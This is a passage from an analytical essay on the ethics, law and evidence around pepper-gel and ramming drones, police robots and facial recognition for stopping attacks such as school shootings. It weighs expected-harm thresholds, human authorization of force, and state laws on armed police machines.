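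D is only a tenth of C because most philosophers of self-defence discount harm to a person who has made himself a legitimate target by attacking. An attacker's eyes still hurt as much as anyone else's, and anyone who rejects the discount can set D at 1, which raises the threshold for gel to 20%.

Gel has to do better than both the siren and doing nothing. In a real attack, it does 4.9 units of net good, 2.9 more than the siren. In a false alarm, it does 0.99 units more harm than the siren. Gel is therefore better than the siren only when 2.9p > 0.99(1 − p), or when p is above about 25%. Between 17% and 25%, gel is better than doing nothing but worse than the siren.

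The table gives the average net benefit of each response at four probabilities. Three of these probabilities are the precision of the imaginary camera network described earlier with no second check (0.9%), with a check that the same lookalikes can fool (13%) and with an independent check (47%).

| Probability that the attack is real | Siren | Pepper gel | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.01 | −0.95 | Siren, barely |
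| 13% | 0.25 | −0.23 | Siren |
| 20% | 0.39 | 0.18 | Siren |
| 47% | 0.93 | 1.77 | Pepper gel |

With these values, the quality of the second check determines whether the system may use gel. An operator who believed the figure was 47% when it was 13% would spray people when only a siren was justified.

The top row makes the siren look better than it is, because the formula treats each alarm as a separate event. At a precision of 0.9%, the network would sound about 100 false alarms a day, and people would soon start ignoring them. If that reduced the siren's benefit in a real attack from 2 units to 0.5, its threshold would rise to about 2%. The siren would then no longer be worth sounding on the software's detection alone, and a silent message to a guard would be better.

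### Why gel must beat the siren

A test of proportionality roughly compares a response with doing nothing, and a test of necessity also compares it with milder responses. Lazar (2012) argues in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* that a defender must compare his options in pairs, asking for each milder option whether the extra harm he can expect to prevent with the harsher one justifies the extra harm he risks inflicting.

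Lazar illustrates this with pairs of numbers. One option inflicts 10 units of harm and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second inflicts five more units to avert only four more, so one unit of harm serves no purpose and the option is unnecessary. The same applies to gel when there is a 20% chance that the attack is real. Gel then inflicts 0.82 units of harm on average and averts 1, so it is better than doing nothing. But the siren inflicts almost nothing and averts 0.4. Choosing gel over the siren adds about 0.81 units of harm to avert only another 0.6, so gel is unnecessary.

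Lazar rejects the rule that a defender must use the mildest response that has any chance of working. Suppose a victim can either disarm his attacker, which would break her rib and give him a 50% chance of surviving, or shoot her dead, which would give him a 90% chance. That rule would make him try to disarm her even if his chance of success were only 10%, as though his own life hardly mattered. But if disarming her had an 85% chance of success, killing her for the other five percentage points would be hard to justify. A protective system therefore need not try every milder response first, but it needs a good reason to skip any of them.

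Lazar offers no formula for this trade-off and says that exact probabilities are never available in practice. The invented values above are therefore best used to check whether a policy is consistent, and they can't settle a close case.

Whether an alternative counts as available depends on what the defender could know. Lazar imagines a man who shoots an attacker because he does not know about a hidden button that would have raised a barrier between them. The shooting still counts as necessary given the man's evidence. The operator of a protective system has less excuse for overlooking an alternative, since it knows what it has installed. If the system controls a fire door between the attacker and everyone else, closing that door is an available option, and a designer who forgot to include that option can't call using the gel necessary.

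The operator also decides what equipment to buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender who destroys his own Taser and then has to use a gun has probably violated the necessity requirement, and that a defender who expected the attack and deliberately left his Taser at home perhaps has too. By the same reasoning, a school that buys drones with gel but no loudspeaker can't justify each use of gel by saying that the drone had nothing milder. This argument weakens as the milder equipment gets more expensive, but loudspeakers are cheap.

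A mild response can also help the system tell attackers from innocent people. Suppose a system has 100 alerts, of which 20 are real, and each time a voice tells the person to put down what he is holding. If 90% of the innocent people and 30% of the attackers comply, 8 innocent people and 14 attackers remain, so the probability that any one of them is an attacker rises from 20% to about 64%. The warning takes a few seconds, which may be too long if someone is already shooting. People who are deaf, wear headphones or don't understand the language will also be overrepresented among the eight innocent people, and a system that treated a failure to respond as defiance would spray them repeatedly.

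### Robots in a virtual school shooting

Few real values exist for these harms, and B is the hardest to measure because researchers can't stage a real shooting to count the lives a robot would save. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) reports an experiment in which 150 male students and staff at a university played a school shooter. Each man had five minutes to walk through a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado and shoot as many simulated people as he could.

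In most groups, two simulated robots tried to interfere, one on each floor. "Passive" robots followed the gunman at a distance of five metres, while "aggressive" ones raced to where a model predicted he would be five seconds later. Some robots did nothing else, some also used flashing lights and a siren, and some added puffs of smoke once a second. The researchers left out passive robots without smoke because participants in pilot runs had rarely noticed them. That left five groups of 30.

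| Condition | Mean number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Aggressive robot alone | 32.1 |
| Aggressive robot with lights and siren | 29.2 |
| Passive robot with lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 |
| Aggressive robot with lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 |

The most effective robot cut the number of victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. Smoke seems to account for most of that reduction. Adding lights and a siren to an aggressive robot made only a small difference that chance could easily explain. Adding smoke as well reduced the number of victims by another 35.6%, and that result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

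The correction is needed because a researcher who tests many hypotheses will probably find some that look true by luck, and the team had registered 45. Correcting for this weakened the paper's broadest claim, that robots of any kind help. The four robot groups together averaged 26.2 victims. Before the correction, the comparison with no robot had a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if robots had no effect. After the correction, the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The result for the most effective robot remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.001.

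The experiment also leaves open whether the robot needs to be aggressive. An aggressive robot with smoke did better than a passive one with smoke, but the difference was not statistically significant, even before the correction. With only 30 men in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, a robot that races through a corridor full of children is more likely to knock one over than a robot that hangs back, and the study does not establish that the extra danger would save anyone.

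These robots were also far better than any that a school could buy. They had no faulty sensors or delays, they received the gunman's location from the simulation, and their top speed was 30% above his walking speed. The simulated pupils and teachers hid or fled according to a script, and the researchers did not measure whether smoke slowed their escape. They also did not test a gunman who learned to ignore the robots or destroyed them. The paper warns of false alarms, of pupils who set the robots off for fun, and of robots that get in the way of rescuers.

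The participants were playing a part, and nobody was going to shoot back. McClurg cites earlier work with the same method in which role-players resembled real school shooters in number of shots, accuracy and number of victims. This suggests that the participants shot realistically, but it gives less reason to think that a real gunman, who may expect to die, would react to a robot as a paid volunteer does.

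The paper is also inconsistent about the group without robots. One passage says the condition came "from a previous study", while others include it among the 150 participants whom the researchers recruited and randomly assigned to groups. If the group came from an earlier study, the men in it may have differed from the others in some way that affected the result, which would make the 46.6% figure less reliable. The comparison between robots with and without smoke does not depend on that group, so it is more reliable. It supports further research on smoke, but nobody should use 46.6% as the value of B for a real school.

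### Limits that come before the sum

Even with good values, the formula gives unacceptable answers if it is the only rule. Suppose there is a gunman in a crowded canteen, where gel would prevent 500 units of harm and the siren 200, and the other values stay the same. Gel then beats the siren whenever the probability of an attack is above about 0.33%, so a system that followed the formula could spray about 300 innocent people for every gunman. The law generally requires anyone who uses force in defence to believe that it is needed, and a police officer who thought the odds were 300 to one against an attack could not claim to believe that one was happening.

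The formula also doesn't account for when an attack would happen, so a 30% chance of an attack next month would justify using gel today. Nor does it distinguish violence from other causes of displeasure. A preacher who annoys ten thousand commuters could cause more total displeasure than one spray of gel would cause him, in which case the formula would justify spraying him.

Adding up harms can also fail victims. If sixty men were beating one victim, spraying all of them would do 6 units of harm, at 0.1 each, to prevent 5. A system that compared these totals would leave him to the mob because there were so many attackers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the common view that a person under lethal attack by a gang may kill many of the attackers if that is the only way to survive. It quotes the philosopher Frances Kamm, who would compare the wrong to be avoided with what the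 defender must do to each wrongdoer individually. Many philosophers doubt that the number who may be killed is unlimited, particularly if some attackers are only partly to blame, but that worry is much weaker when each attacker will probably suffer half an hour of pain at worst.

The system should therefore rule out responses that break the legal limits before it compares any harms. It should not use force unless someone is using violence or is about to, the evidence is good enough for a reasonable person to believe this, and the force is proportionate for each person it hits. The formula can then help choose among the remaining responses. Giving each right a large value inside the sum would not have the same effect, because a large enough B would always outweigh it, and whoever set the values could decide how large B had to be. The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law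 enforcement* (2020) follows a similar order, with general principles on the use of force before its discussion of particular weapons.

### Trading one person's rights for other people's safety

A critic could accept these limits and still object to the calculation. Even with a 25% threshold, the operator is willing to spray up to three innocent people for each attacker. Those people gave up none of their rights, and they get hurt to make others safer.

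Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took this kind of objection seriously in 2006, when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The passengers on such a plane would probably die anyway, but the court held that the state may not treat them as mere objects in an operation to save others.

Many philosophers are less strict and think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one innocent person. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, that person keeps his right not to be killed, so the good achieved must be much greater than the harm. One can apply this to the formula by giving extra weight to harm to innocent people. If it counts three times as much, gel is a better choice than the siren only when an attack is more than about 51% likely. This weight changes the threshold more than the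 discount on the attacker's pain does, since counting his pain in full would raise the original 25% only to about 33%.

Defenders of the calculation can also argue that everyone can expect to gain from it. The philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that although careful drivers occasionally kill pedestrians, nobody has a right to insist that other people never drive, because driving benefits nearly everyone. A school could make the same argument about its drones, since each pupil accepts a tiny risk of being sprayed by mistake in return for protection from a gunman.

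Quong's own theory, however, distinguishes the careful driver from the homeowner who aims at the innocent twin. The homeowner wrongs the twin, even if her evidence was good, because she treats him as someone she may shoot, whereas the driver does not assume that the pedestrian lacks any rights. A drone that sprays a boy because the system mistakes him for an attacker is much more like the homeowner. The argument from shared benefit therefore works for a siren or a locked door, which imposes a small burden on everybody, but not for force aimed at one person. It is weaker still if the mistakes fall mainly on one group of pupils, who would then bear most of the harm from a system meant to protect everyone.

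A system without explicit values for each harm still makes a trade-off between stopping attackers and hurting innocent people. If it fires whenever a confidence score exceeds 80, somebody chose 80, and that choice determines how many innocent people it will hit for each attacker. A human guard has a threshold too, though he couldn't state it and it may change with his mood or the suspect's skin colour. If an operator publishes its values, parents can at least dispute them.

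The objection seems right about low thresholds for force but mistaken about calculation in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, innocent people harmed as the lesser evil are widely thought to deserve compensation, while attackers are not. An operator that had to compensate every innocent person it sprayed would have a reason to estimate C honestly.

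## Using force through drones and robots

The person who decides to spray or strike someone with a drone or robot may be in another state. American police first used a robot to kill a man in 2016, by having it carry a bomb to him.

### Dallas, San Francisco and the Taser drone

On 7 July 2016 a gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers and injured nine other people, then held out in a college building. After negotiations failed, the police attached explosives to a remote-controlled robot, drove it close to him and set them off. *San Francisco police approved to deploy 'killer robots'* (Har and Lauer, 2022) reports that the Dallas police were the first to kill a suspect with a robot. The police chief, David Brown, argued that any other option would have put his officers in grave danger.

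People made every decision in Dallas, and the robot's role was to let them kill from a safe distance. Its makers had intended it for bomb disposal, so the police gained an armed robot without asking anyone for permission to buy one.

In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots armed with explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. The board voted because a new California law required police forces to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval for its use. After a week of protest, the board reversed itself and banned deadly force by robots. Without the state law, the public might have learned of the policy only after a robot had killed someone.

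Axon, which sells the drone system used in Redmond, also makes Tasers, and in 2022 it planned to mount them on drones. Its AI ethics board considered a limited trial with police and voted 8 to 4 against it. Then a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and in early June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Smith, the company's founder, compared the drones to fire sprinklers in *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings*. Nine members of the ethics board resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

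Smith had proposed three rules for such drones. The drones must never be able to kill, a trained police official with the authority to act must make each decision to use force, and an oversight committee must review every use. No manufacturer can guarantee that a drone will never kill, since any weapon strong enough to stop a determined attacker will occasionally do so. The second rule is sensible, but the companies that have followed Axon into schools do not clearly meet it.

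### How the drones at Deltona would stop a gunman

Campus Guardian Angel, a start-up in Austin, Texas, offers schools a similar drone that carries pepper gel instead of a Taser. LaGrone visited Deltona High School in Florida while workers were installing 13 boxes of three drones each, in places such as the cafeteria, the gym and the auditorium. The company told her that it had chosen a few strategic locations and was not trying to protect the whole school.

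A staff member who sees a gunman presses an alarm, which also alerts the police and can lock down the school. A team in Austin, more than 1,000 miles away, then takes over. Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a team in which one member tracks the gunman, another picks the best views from the school's cameras, and several talk to teachers and police. The team also has a tactical commander, usually someone who has carried out hostage rescues. The pilots, some of them professional drone racers, launch the drones and steer them with onboard cameras and a three-dimensional map of the building.

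DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) reports that an AI camera can also activate the drones if it detects a weapon. Most other accounts mention only alarms that people press. If DroneXL is right, the kind of software that misidentified crisps as a gun could activate a drone, though a pilot would still have to fly it and decide how to use it.

If the gunman has not fired, the operators use the drone's radio to try to persuade him to put the weapon down. The Washington Times (2025) reported that if he refused, they would use sirens, then pepper balls, flash-bang grenades and finally a drone flown into him hard enough to knock him over. In more recent accounts, gel replaces most of the pepper balls. If he is already shooting people, the operators go straight to gel or ramming, the company's director of tactical operations told AFP in the interview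 that Geo News published.

The company aims to respond within five seconds, reach the gunman within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. The public evidence that it can do so comes largely from demonstrations, such as one at a Colorado school in which a drone knocked over a dummy. Safety experts warn, Education Week reports, that real shootings are far less predictable than staged ones.

By October 2026 nobody had used the drones in a real shooting, according to Roebuck, and in at least five schools the system was not yet operational. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had counted nine schools due to receive it that year: five in Georgia, three in Florida and one in Colorado.

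The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, told Central Florida Public Media (*Drones vs. active shooter*, 2026) that most mass shootings are over in two minutes, but most of the incidents the FBI could time lasted longer. Even so, the police would often arrive too late, and a drone that reached the gunman in 30 seconds instead of 15 could still be useful.

Doors are a bigger problem than speed. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, notes that the drones cannot fly through closed doors, and that their lances can break only windows without ballistic film. Schools close their doors first in a lockdown, so the alarm that launches the drones may also confine them to the corridors. If so, they could still do some good there, but they could not reach a gunman inside a classroom, which is where the gunman was in Uvalde.

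Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their alarms at once, so it can be hard to work out where the gunman is before he moves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worries that a gunman could shoot at the drone and hit the people fleeing behind it. The demonstrations, which use a dummy, therefore leave out most of what would make a real attack hard to stop, though this doesn't prove that the drones would fail.

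### Asking for permission without waiting for it

In November 2025, The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorize force against a shooter. Roebuck's October 2026 account describes a looser rule, under which the company will ask the police for permission to use force but will not wait for an answer in an emergency.

There is a good argument for letting a drone pilot act without waiting for approval. A teacher who tackles a gunman needs nobody's permission, and it would be perverse to make a pilot watch a massacre until an officer responded. The Parkland gunman shot 34 people in under four minutes, about one every seven seconds. At that rate, a ten-second wait for approval would mean one or two more people shot.

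The company launches its drones only when someone has reported an active shooter, so operators will regard every launch as an emergency. If they alone decide when the emergency exception applies, they will rarely have to ask permission. A pilot who wrongly believes that a boy is holding a rifle will also be sure that there is no time to ask.

A bystander also has an excuse for lacking a procedure, because he did not expect the attack. A company that trains for such attacks under contract can agree with the school and the police months beforehand on what its pilots may do. That agreement should state what a pilot has to see before using force without permission. A fair test would be seeing a person fire at others. A report that someone has a gun should not be enough, because that person could be a pupil with a toy.

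Much also depends on how the operators check the alarm. Khristof Oborski, the company's director of tactical operations, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that his team relies heavily on local police and on officers stationed in schools to verify a threat. The team also listens to the person who raised the alarm, and he treats frantic screaming as a strong sign that the danger is real.

A scream is evidence that the caller is sincere, and it may help to identify accidental alarms. But a teacher who mistakes a stage prop for a rifle is also sincere and will scream just as loudly, while one hiding in a cupboard from a real gunman may whisper. An officer in the building who can see the boy is a much better check, so the operators should still try to reach one while the drones are in the air.

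### Joh, Asaro and Heyns on machine force

The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh wrote "Policing Police Robots" in 2016, after the Dallas killing. She expected that some future police robots would be artificially intelligent and able to use force lawfully against people. She thought they might make arrests safer for suspects as well as officers, and she urged lawmakers to write rules before police forces owned such machines.

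Existing rules on the use of force fit drones and robots badly. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, and allow for the split-second decisions officers make in danger. A drone pilot in Austin is neither on the scene nor in danger. He may have only seconds to save a pupil, so some allowance for haste seems right, but he cannot claim the allowance courts make for an officer's fear.

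Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, asked in "Hands Up, Don't Shoot!" (2016) how a designer could build the rules on police use of force into a robot. Software might learn to recognize raised hands, but an officer must also judge whether someone intends harm and has the means to do it, and notice when a person who ignores an order is deaf or confused. Asaro concluded that designers should not automate violent force against people.

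Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2016 that the case against fully autonomous weapons is stronger in policing than in war. Soldiers may attack people for being enemy fighters, but police have a duty to protect everyone, including the suspect. Human rights law also requires police to judge each use of force on the individual facts. Heyns also thought it an affront to dignity for a machine to decide that a person should die.

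He concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no place in law enforcement. Where a person keeps that control, he thought, technology can help them act well, and society may then hold them to a higher standard. On this view, the pilots at Deltona would be permissible in principle, though they would have fewer excuses than a frightened officer in the corridor.

The argument from dignity is strongest when the machine kills. It is harder to see why spraying a gunman with gel offends his dignity more when software does it than when a pilot does, particularly while he is shooting children. Asaro's argument about judgement does not weaken in the same way, because software that can't tell a gunman from a boy with a prop is as likely to target the wrong person with gel as with bullets.

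### A lump of plastic can afford to wait

Police officers often justify a shooting by saying that they feared for their lives, but a drone has no life to lose. "If we get shot, we don't care, we're just a lump of plastic," Marston said in remarks that The Droning Company published.

The best argument for sending a machine is that it can be destroyed without anyone being hurt. A drone could have hovered in front of Tamir Rice, the boy with the replica gun in Cleveland, and asked him to put it down. If the gun had been real and he had fired, the city would have lost only a drone. A machine should therefore never use force merely to protect itself. Someone who bats a drone away has damaged property, and a designer who treated this as an attack would lose the machine's main advantage.

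The advantage is much smaller when the gunman is aiming at other people, because each second the drone waits puts them at risk, regardless of its own safety. The argument therefore supports using machines to talk to an armed man who is alone in a park or a locked room, but it gives little guidance on how quickly they should use force in a school corridor.

Critics usually reply that distance makes force easier to use. In 2022 the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that police would shock people more readily if doing so felt like a video game. In CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project said that officers at a distance may not grasp how serious their actions are.

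There is little direct evidence about police drones, but Tasers offer a partial test because they also gave officers a less risky way to use force. In a randomized trial with the City of London Police, Ariel and colleagues (2019) found that officers used force 48% more often on shifts when some of them carried Tasers. They almost never fired the Tasers, so the increase came from other kinds of force. The researchers suspected that the sight of a weapon made both officers and the people they faced more aggressive. In Chicago, Ba and Grogger (2018) found no sign that giving Tasers to patrol officers reduced the use of guns.

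These studies give reason to doubt that a milder weapon will simply replace a deadlier one. They don't establish that distance leads officers to use more force, since a Taser works at a few metres and its user can still be hurt. A remote pilot is also calmer than an officer in a fight, with colleagues present and a recording being made. The safest conclusion is that a police force with armed drones would probably use force in some situations where it now uses none, and any estimate of the benefits should allow for that.

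Six years after Dallas, experts told Har and Lauer that police rarely used robots as weapons. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, recalled that companies had offered police departments specialized claymore mines for ending standoffs, and that the departments had not wanted them.

### What the UN Basic Principles require

A United Nations congress adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials in Havana in 1990. The principles are not a treaty, but courts and human rights bodies often rely on them. They require officials to try non-violent means first as far as possible. Officials may use firearms against people only in narrow circumstances, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and may intentionally kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

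The Dallas bomb is hard to assess by that last test. The gunman had just murdered five officers and said he would kill more, and anyone who stormed his position might well have died. But he was cornered, and a robot that could carry a bomb to him could presumably have carried tear gas. A machine gives the police more alternatives, and they must explain why they rejected each one. The killing may have been unavoidable if the gunman could still have shot people while the gas took effect, but the police would need to show that he could have.

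The Deltona plan does better on some points. Asking an armed pupil through a drone to put down his gun is a non-violent means. Using force immediately while he is shooting is consistent with the principles, which let officials omit a warning before they use a firearm if giving one would create a risk of death to others. The principles also require officers to identify themselves. Drone operators should therefore say whom they represent, because a frightened pupil has no particular reason to obey an unidentified operator in Texas.

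Governments should also carefully evaluate incapacitating weapons before deploying them, to limit the danger to uninvolved people, but there appears to be no independent published evaluation of these drones. Officials must also get medical help to anyone they injure as soon as possible. The company has a paramedic who can advise teachers through the app, but somebody in the building still has to wash the gel out of the injured person's eyes, and during a lockdown everyone nearby may be behind a locked door.

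The principles apply to officials with police powers. A private company's drone racers are not officials, so a state that pays for their service should write the same duties into the contract. Otherwise the state could avoid its own standards by hiring a company to use force.

### Ramming, shocks and other less-lethal force

The medical studies of pepper spray described earlier do not cover injuries from being hit by a drone. The Colorado Sun reports that each drone weighs 2.5 pounds and rams at 60 miles an hour. At that weight and speed, it would strike with about 410 joules of kinetic energy. A baseball thrown at 90 miles an hour has about 120 joules, and baseballs have killed children by hitting them in the chest.

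The comparison is rough, because a drone spreads the blow over a larger area and may break. The published specifications also differ. The Washington Times gave a weight of four to six pounds and a top speed of 70 miles an hour. A six-pound drone at that speed would carry over three times as much energy as the one in Colorado. Marston told The Colorado Sun that a person hit by the drones will be in extreme pain, but "You probably don't die." He is probably right, but a drone that misses the gunman could hit a pupil behind him just as hard.

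Injuries from rubber bullets and similar projectiles give some idea of what blunt force does. In a second review published in 2017, Haar and colleagues found records of 1,984 people injured by such projectiles. Of these, 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Blows to the head and neck caused about half the deaths and more than four fifths of the disabilities. Like the figures for chemical irritants, these probably overstate the risk. Still, they show that a drone pilot must not aim at the head or neck, though a pilot flying at 60 miles an hour after a running man may have little choice about where to aim.

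Tasers have the longest record. EFF cites a 2021 USA Today count of more than 500 people killed by police use of Tasers since 2010. Bozeman and colleagues (2009) followed 1,201 people on whom American police had used Tasers and found that 99.75% had no injury or only a mild one. Both findings can be true, because police use Tasers so often that even a very small risk adds up to many deaths. Two of the three serious injuries in the study were head injuries from falls. A shocked person can't put out their hands to break a fall, which would be especially dangerous on a school staircase.

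All these risks are acceptable when the target is a gunman in the act of killing, since police would otherwise shoot him, but they matter when the target is anyone else. A threshold for force that assumes the only harm is half an hour of sore eyes is far too low for a machine that can also fracture a skull, so an operator should set a separate, higher threshold for ramming.

### Laws and bills on armed police machines

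American law on armed drones varies by state. North Dakota has banned lethal weapons on police drones since 2015, which leaves police free to arm them with less-lethal ones. Virginia bars state and local agencies from deploying any weaponized drone, except at a rocket and naval site. A 2018 federal law forbids anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows it. But the FAA regulates airspace and generally does not regulate flights indoors, where the school drones would mostly operate.

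In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill banning weapons on robots and drones, with no exception for the police, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Police Magazine (2024) reports that he did so because police sometimes use remote-controlled robots to drive armed suspects out of barricaded buildings with less-lethal force. This is a fair objection to a blanket ban, but an exception for such cases would have addressed it.

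The Massachusetts House of Representatives voted almost unanimously for a bill that would ban weaponized robots, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics* describes the bill, which would also forbid using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain anyone. Police could still use robots for bomb disposal and in emergencies with an imminent threat. They would need a warrant where the constitution requires one, and would have to report regularly on their use of robots.

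Proposals in New York differ on whether police could use armed robots. Legilist's *S 3049* (2025) summarizes a state bill that would bar police from using robots that are armed or might injure someone, and from using robots for surveillance. The bill has been in committee since January 2026. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a proposal to ban armed robots and drones for civilians but exempt the police and the military. A New York City bill would make the police department's own policy against arming robots permanent, but its sponsor says it does not apply to drones.

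These differences determine whether a law would cover a system like the one at Deltona. A ban on police robots would not cover it, both because the machines are drones and because a private company flies them. The state proposal on civilian robots covers chemical agents, so it would apparently outlaw pepper gel on the company's drones but still let the police buy the same machines.

Other lawmakers want more armed drones. In 2026, the Office of Senator Jim Justice announced a bill for an FAA pilot programme on police drones that carry non-lethal devices, for use in emergencies such as shootings and hostage-taking. Florida and Georgia have each approved about $550,000 for the school drones. A 2025 Texas bill proposed letting schools use drone systems in place of the armed guards that state law requires (DroneLife, 2025). Replacing the guards would be a mistake with the present system, because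 Campus Guardian Angel depends on officers in schools to find out whether an alarm is real.

EFF wants legislatures to ban weaponized police drones and robots. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, published by EFF on 30 November, Guariglia (2026) warned that many Americans have no legal protection against armed police machines. In June, EFF had called for a ban that covers both drones and robots and forbids every kind of bodily harm, including pepper spray, Tasers and ramming. It had also said that cities should not buy weaponized machines. EFF also pointed out that whether police arm their drones currently depends more on manufacturers' promises than on any law. Skydio's chief executive had just said it was misguided for a company to write such restrictions for its military customers.

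EFF is surely right to treat drones and robots alike, because it makes no difference to a victim whether the machine that hit him flies or walks. Its demand to forbid all bodily harm is more debatable, because the rule would let an officer shoot a gunman dead but forbid a drone pilot to spray him with gel, even if the gel would have worked. EFF answers that the gel is unproven and that police would soon use armed drones on protesters and shoplifters. A legislature that shared this fear could ban deadly force by police machines and allow less-lethal force only against someone who is trying to kill or gravely injure another person. It would have to watch closely for attempts to widen that exception.

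### Three ways of authorizing force

Under advance authorization, the school and the police agree on written conditions, and a pilot may use force whenever he sees that those conditions are met. Under live authorization, an officer must approve each use of force at the time. Under full autonomy, software selects the target and applies the force.

| Method | Speed | Typical error | Responsibility |
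|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authorization | As fast as the pilot can judge the scene | The pilot misreads what he sees, or the conditions are too broad | The pilot, and the officials who wrote the conditions |
| Live authorization | Slower by the time it takes to reach an officer and explain | The officer trusts the pilot's description, or answers too late | The officer who approved and the pilot who asked |
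| Full autonomy | Almost instant once the drone arrives | The software repeats one mistake in every school | The operator and the maker, though nobody chose this particular use |

Live authorization provides a second check on the pilot when the officer has her own view of the gunman. If she knows only what the pilot tells her, she will nearly always agree with him, and requiring her approval adds little more than a delay and a record that she gave it.

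Full autonomy would save perhaps a second or two, the time a pilot who is already watching the gunman needs to decide whether to use the gel. The company's targets are for the drones to reach him within 15 seconds and stop him within another 45. Software could save more time at the start by opening the boxes and launching the drones as soon as a microphone detects gunfire. A false alarm would do little harm at that stage, so the launch can be automatic even if the use of force can't. The virtual robots that reduced casualties in McClurg's experiment used smoke and lights and never struck anyone.

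A drone that loses contact with its pilot should keep its siren and lights going and wait for the link to return. The strongest argument for autonomy is that a pilot 1,000 miles away can lose the link at the worst moment, and a gunman might bring a jammer. But a drone that chose its own targets whenever it lost contact would be most independent exactly when nobody could correct it, and a hijacker might exploit that.

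Whether a drone pilot needs an officer's approval to use force should depend on whether anyone is being hurt. If a boy walks down a corridor with what appears to be a rifle but has not pointed it at anyone, the operators have time to talk to him and find an officer, who should have to approve any use of force. Once the pilot can see someone shooting or stabbing people, he should be able to use force under conditions that the school, the police and the parents have read beforehand, and tell the officer as he does so. If he can't see the attack because the camera is blocked or the door is shut, he shouldn't use force based on the alarm alone.

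## Keeping surveillance confined to protection

A drone pilot can see an attack only where there is a camera, and nobody knows beforehand where an attack will happen. An operator that wants to protect people therefore always has a reason to install another camera.

### Why protection pulls towards watching everyone

Suppose cameras cover a fifth of the places where people in a town attack each other, and the software detects 95% of the attacks in view. The system detects 19% of all attacks. Perfect software would raise this only to 20%, while covering twice as many places would raise it to 38%. An operator under pressure to miss fewer attacks will usually gain more by covering more places than by improving detection.

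There are similar reasons to keep recordings. A gunman may have walked round the school on three earlier afternoons, and nobody can find that out unless the footage still exists. Engineers also want old recordings to train better detectors, and can rarely predict which ones they will need. After an attack, the public will ask why the system missed the warning signs, but nobody investigates why it recorded millions of harmless afternoons. Bostrom's case for monitoring everyone takes this reasoning to its limit, because he required that every attempt be stopped.

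Other public services also resist the pressure to watch people more closely. A fire brigade would miss fewer fires if it stationed an officer in every kitchen, but people don't want that much monitoring. A public authority can likewise decide how much surveillance to allow, then seek the most protection possible within that limit. Staffing used to limit surveillance because someone had to watch the screens, but software can now do this at very little cost.

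### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition is the best-documented case, because London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publish a log of every deployment. Software converts measurements of each face that passes the camera into a list of numbers called a template. It compares this with the template of everyone on a watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score reaches the threshold, an officer receives an alert, compares the camera image with the watchlist picture and decides whether to stop the person.

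These systems identify wanted people rather than detect violence, so they will raise an alert for a wanted man buying bread but not for a man who has a knife and no police record.

As with gun-detection software, a stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts but more misses, in this case of wanted people who have aged or turned their heads. A longer watchlist produces more false alerts because it includes more people whom a passer-by might resemble. Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured both effects when it tested the Met's software in 2023. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognized 89% of the volunteers on the list. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 60,000 with a list of 1,000 people, and about one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000.

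The Met now uses a stricter threshold (0.64 for every deployment) and longer lists (about 15,000 to 19,000 people), according to its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). Most of the pictures come from police custody, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. The lists include people wanted by the police or courts, and others, such as sex offenders and stalkers, who must obey court-ordered conditions.

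### What the London figures establish

The table compares the Met's results with those of the British Transport Police, who ran a trial at London railway stations using software from the same maker, NEC. The Met's earlier figures come from its annual report, as summarized in Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. The railway figures come from Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

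| Force and period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 962 | 10 |
| Met, January to 7 September 2026 | about 4.07 million | 2,435 | 1,266 | 13 |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In 2026 the Met's system gave one false alert for roughly every 313,000 faces, and more than 99% of its alerts were correct. Fewer than 1% of alerts from the imaginary gun detector described earlier were correct, because its false alarm rate was about 30 times higher than the Met's and its targets were far rarer. Wanted people are evidently quite common on a busy high street, since about one face in 1,700 set off an alert in London.

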